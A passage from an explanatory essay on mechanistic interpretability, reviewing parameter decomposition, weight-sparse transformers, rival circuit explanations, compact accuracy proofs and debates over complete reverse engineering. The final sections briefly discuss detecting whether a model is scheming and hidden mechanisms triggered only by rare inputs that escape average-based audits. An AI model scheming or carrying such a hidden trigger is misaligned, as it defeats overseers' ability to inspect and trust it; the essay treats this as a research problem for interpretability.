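The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition, because v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂ are perpendicular even when v₁ and v₂ are not. Each of its terms mixes the two mechanisms equally, so an analyst who relied on it would find the right number of mechanisms but misdescribe both.

### Using activity to split the weights

The weights alone cannot show which side of that equation describes the real mechanisms. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use the network's activity to narrow the choice. Their method is a form of parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that are each in use only some of the time. If x is the input to a weight matrix, they approximate the output by

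ŷ = Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c.

Component c reads along the direction v_c and writes along the direction u_c. These directions don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be far more components than the matrix has dimensions. The gate g_c is 1 if the component is in use at a given token and 0 otherwise. Cao and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder alongside the components and tie each gate to one of its features, so a component is in use only when its feature is active.

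The researchers tested one matrix in each of three models, with an average of 32 components in use per token. In the intruder test, a language model is given four texts on which one component is in use and one text from another component, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing scores 0.20. In the editing test, the researchers removed the components that most affected a chosen feature and measured the ratio of the change in that feature to the change in other features. The table gives this ratio as a multiple of the result for random components. VPD is an earlier method that its developers had demonstrated on a four-layer model.

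| Model | Intruder test, new method | Intruder test, VPD | Editing, new method | Editing, VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.57 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.9 |

Someone who had tried only VPD on the two larger models might have concluded that their weights had no readable parts. The new components are still far from cleanly separate. Even in Qwen3 8B, the target feature changed only about 5% as much as the other features.

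Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and looked for the indirect-object mechanisms. They found components for repeated names in early heads and traced their output to a later head that steers attention away from the repeated name. Deleting two components from that later head greatly weakened its characteristic attention pattern. They knew from earlier work which heads to inspect, so this was more a check of the method than a discovery. Some components were also coarser than expected. One represented "token following a name" when the task requires "token after John".

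The full decomposition has 442,368 components. Their reading and writing directions contain about a billion numbers, 12 times as many as the 85 million weights in the original matrices. An explanation of one behaviour can be much shorter because it needs few of the components. A complete account would be simpler than the network only if short labels could replace most of the billion numbers.

### Networks trained to have separate parts

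In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the network instead of the method of analysis. They trained small transformers on Python code and, at every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily take part in many computations at once.

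The researchers gave the models 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with the rest of the model held at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects opening quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

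Understanding another circuit made it possible to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, the model averages an open-bracket signal over all the preceding tokens. In a simplified version, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2 and one bracket gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates nested lists from flat ones. But after 20 tokens, a nested list averages only 0.1, so the model should mistake it for a flat one. The real model failed on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

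Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. The team has not gone beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. In the circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

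Sparse training shows that networks can have readable parts, but ordinary networks may still lack them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports explanations for many individual weights in sparse models but not for those in dense ones. To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, together with maps that translate activity between them. They altered the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

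The small circuits also may not describe what the sparse models do. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, found smaller circuits in sparse models in most comparisons. But the same search also found a circuit for the nonsense task of outputting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun.

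A search for a circuit can create a behaviour by removing components that normally cancel the ones it keeps. Suppose 50 neurons each add 0.1 to an output's logit and another 50 each subtract 0.1. Together they have no effect, but a circuit that keeps only 20 of the positive ones adds 2. Someone who looked only at the circuit would wrongly conclude that the full model favours that output.

In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The replicator searched for circuits on sentences whose two names had opposite genders, where a circuit can also succeed by choosing the pronoun that does not fit the second name. Many searches found a circuit that failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model completed 81% of those sentences correctly. The replicator attributes this failure to the search, not sparse training, and concedes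 that setting the removed nodes to average values instead of zero might have given more faithful circuits. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition suggested removing subsets of the other nodes, chosen either at random or to make the circuit fail, because a circuit that depends on one exact set of removals should then fail.

None of these methods has decomposed every behaviour of a model, so some behaviours could still be collective. But a failed search for parts is weak evidence of that when another choice of parts may succeed. Optimists still have to specify in advance which parts are allowed, because otherwise no failure could count against their view.

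### One network with many explanations

A search for parts can also turn up many explanations that fit, rather than one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed the function perfectly. When they interpreted the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

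Two different logical functions can fit every observation of a single neuron. Suppose the neuron's activity is a + b, where both inputs are 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes "a or b" if an analyst counts anything above 0.5 as "on", and "a and b" if the threshold is 1.5.

Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and looked for neurons whose states matched the algorithms' variables. Exclusive-or can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". The two algorithms have different intermediate steps, yet both fitted the same network. The researchers found 159 ways of matching them to neurons, and all passed a strict causal test, in which an experimenter changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks that the outputs still agree.

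The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody knows how far the problem of multiple valid circuits extends to language models, where an exhaustive search is impossible.

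It is unclear what would count as "the" decomposition of a network. Some rival explanations describe different parts of the same fact. For example, the neuron with activity a + b counts how many inputs are on, and both logic gates follow from that count. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states, which would favour the count over either gate. In other cases, two circuits may be present because the network is redundant, and a complete account would have to include both.

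Hu and colleagues recommend looking for properties that stay the same when the details change. They cite a finding that separately trained sparse autoencoders can learn different individual features that occupy the same subspaces. In that case, the subspace is a better candidate for a part of the network than any one feature.

The existence of several adequate lists of parts undermines the idea that reverse engineering ends with one correct list. It does not support the argument against circuits, which holds only if some behaviour has no adequate set of parts. For some purposes, any of the lists would do. Similarly, classical mechanics has two standard formulations that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both.

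### Collective variables as mechanisms

A circuit assigns roles to parts by definition, so the argument depends on what counts as a part. If only neurons and heads count, the modulo-12 counter spread across a thousand units has no useful circuit, but its rotating plane still explains how it counts. Under this narrow definition, the argument would show only that some mechanistic explanations are not circuits.

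If subspaces and collective variables also count as parts, the counter has a circuit with one node and no longer supports the first premise. The argument must use one definition of "part" throughout to reach its conclusion. The difficult case is a computation with neither separable parts nor a short rule for the whole, which neither a circuit nor a population-level account would explain.

Hu and colleagues propose treating the choice between neurons, features, circuits and population dynamics as a hypothesis, and testing it against neighbouring levels. Researchers often assume instead that a behaviour is organized at the level their method reveals. Hu and colleagues suggest that researchers who find a selective neuron check whether the rest of the population can still perform the computation without it, and that those who find a population pattern check whether a few neurons are enough to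 produce the behaviour.

An experiment on mice shows how population dynamics can be part of a larger mechanism. While a mouse waits to move, activity in a frontal motor area of both hemispheres predicts the coming movement. When researchers briefly silenced the area in one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to what it would have been without the disruption, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Each hemisphere can apparently hold the plan and restore it in the other. This explanation has two parts with clear roles, but each part is a population of neurons whose activity may be collective.

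A collective variable needs the same kind of evidence as any other proposed part. Researchers should be able to set it to a new value, use its rule to predict the network's next state, and find that the prediction holds for inputs they did not use to derive the rule.

### Completeness as a bound on error

A complete account could also cover every input without explaining every detail. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues showed how with small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. They used explanations of the models to write compact proofs that each model's accuracy was at least a certain level.

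The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input. For inputs of four numbers, each from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. A one-line proof can also skip that understanding, but it establishes only that the accuracy is at least zero. With an explanation of the model, a useful bound can be proved in fewer steps than by running every input, because one step can cover all the inputs that a mechanism processes in the same way. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

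Suppose the model's logits are the sum of an explained part and a remainder, and the remainder can change any logit by at most ε. The right answer is then certain to have the highest logit whenever the explained part puts it ahead of every other answer by more than 2ε. The proof only requires counting the inputs with such a lead, not understanding how the remainder works.

This approach has trouble with diffuse computation. Suppose the remainder comes from 100 components, each of which can change a logit by up to 0.05. If the signs of these changes are unrelated, they will typically add up to about 0.5. But a proof that treats each component separately has to allow for a total of 5. One logit could then fall by 5 while another rises by 5, so the proof can guarantee an answer only if the top logit leads by more than 10. Gross and colleagues identified the accumulation of such small, apparently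 structureless errors as a key obstacle.

Completeness in this sense weakens the argument considerably, because the proof can still hold when the model has a collective behaviour, provided its effect stays within the bound. It also partly answers Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection about unusual cases, because the bound limits how many there can be. However, the bound does not identify these inputs or show what the model does with them. A guarantee of 99% accuracy on 16.8 million inputs allows about 168,000 errors, and a single error might be enough for a dangerous behaviour.

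### Ambitious and pragmatic research programmes

Anyone who pursues complete reverse engineering needs a reason to expect that it is possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this expectation the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which neural networks generalize. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed without it.

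They connect understanding with compression. Training data has regularities because the world does, a network generalizes by capturing them, and regularities allow short descriptions. But they note that a compressed computer file is also a short description and does not usually help anyone understand the original. The existence of a short description therefore does not establish the principle. The principle also applies only to algorithms that generalize, while a complete account of a model would also have to include the answers it has memorized and any unreliable rules of thumb it uses.

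Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard than matching a model's outputs. They call an explanation faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activity at each layer. This standard would rule out many of the misleading circuits that pruning can produce, but it may not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues found conflicting algorithms that matched a network's internal states as well as its outputs.

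Lee Sharkey and colleagues are more cautious in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They divide reverse engineering into three steps, which are splitting a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing those descriptions. They consider the first step an unsolved problem.

In late 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a pragmatic vision for the field. They had turned from trying to understand whole models to safety problems where partial understanding might help, and they measured progress on tasks with checkable results. Around the same time, Leo Gao, the lead author of the sparse-weight study, defended the more ambitious aim. He argued that understanding a model's mechanisms could settle questions its behaviour leaves open, such as whether it is scheming, and he regarded smaller and better-tested circuits as real progress. The sparse-weight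 study is less confident, acknowledging that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six research orientations, each with its own goals and assumptions. They also write that it is unclear whether present methods are adequate for the failures that behavioural tests miss. The two programmes disagree more about how much of a network people need to understand than about whether networks have parts. How much people need to understand depends on what they want to do.

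### What needs a complete account

Monitoring a known variable does not require a complete account of the circuit. If a direction in a model's activity reliably indicates that a user is asking for help with a weapon, an operator can watch it without knowing how the model computes it, even if several other decompositions fit the model equally well. The operator does need to know how often the signal is wrong and whether it still works on unfamiliar requests. Many targeted edits do not require a complete account either, provided that experimenters check for side effects.

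Showing that a model has no hidden mechanism is much harder, because the mechanism could be in any part of the model that the account leaves out. About 200 neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. An account that covered 99.9% of that model's MLP neurons would leave out about 460, enough for two mechanisms of that size. A high average score for the account doesn't rule out a hidden mechanism either, because a mechanism that responds only to a rare trigger hardly affects the average.

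As a compromise, Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse counterpart of a large model only on a narrow set of important situations, such as those involving deception. This could support a safety argument about those situations but would miss a mechanism that operates elsewhere. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao's Alignment Forum post about the study (2025), asked how the method would scale to the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

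A collective explanation can sometimes make it easier to show that nothing is missing. In the rank-one network, activity in every direction but one dies away once the input stops, so the network cannot hold a second lasting memory. This can be shown without inspecting individual neurons, and no list of what each neuron responds to could show it. But the guarantee depends on a strict limit on the weights. A transformer has no comparable limit, because its heads and MLP blocks can write to the residual stream in many directions at every layer.
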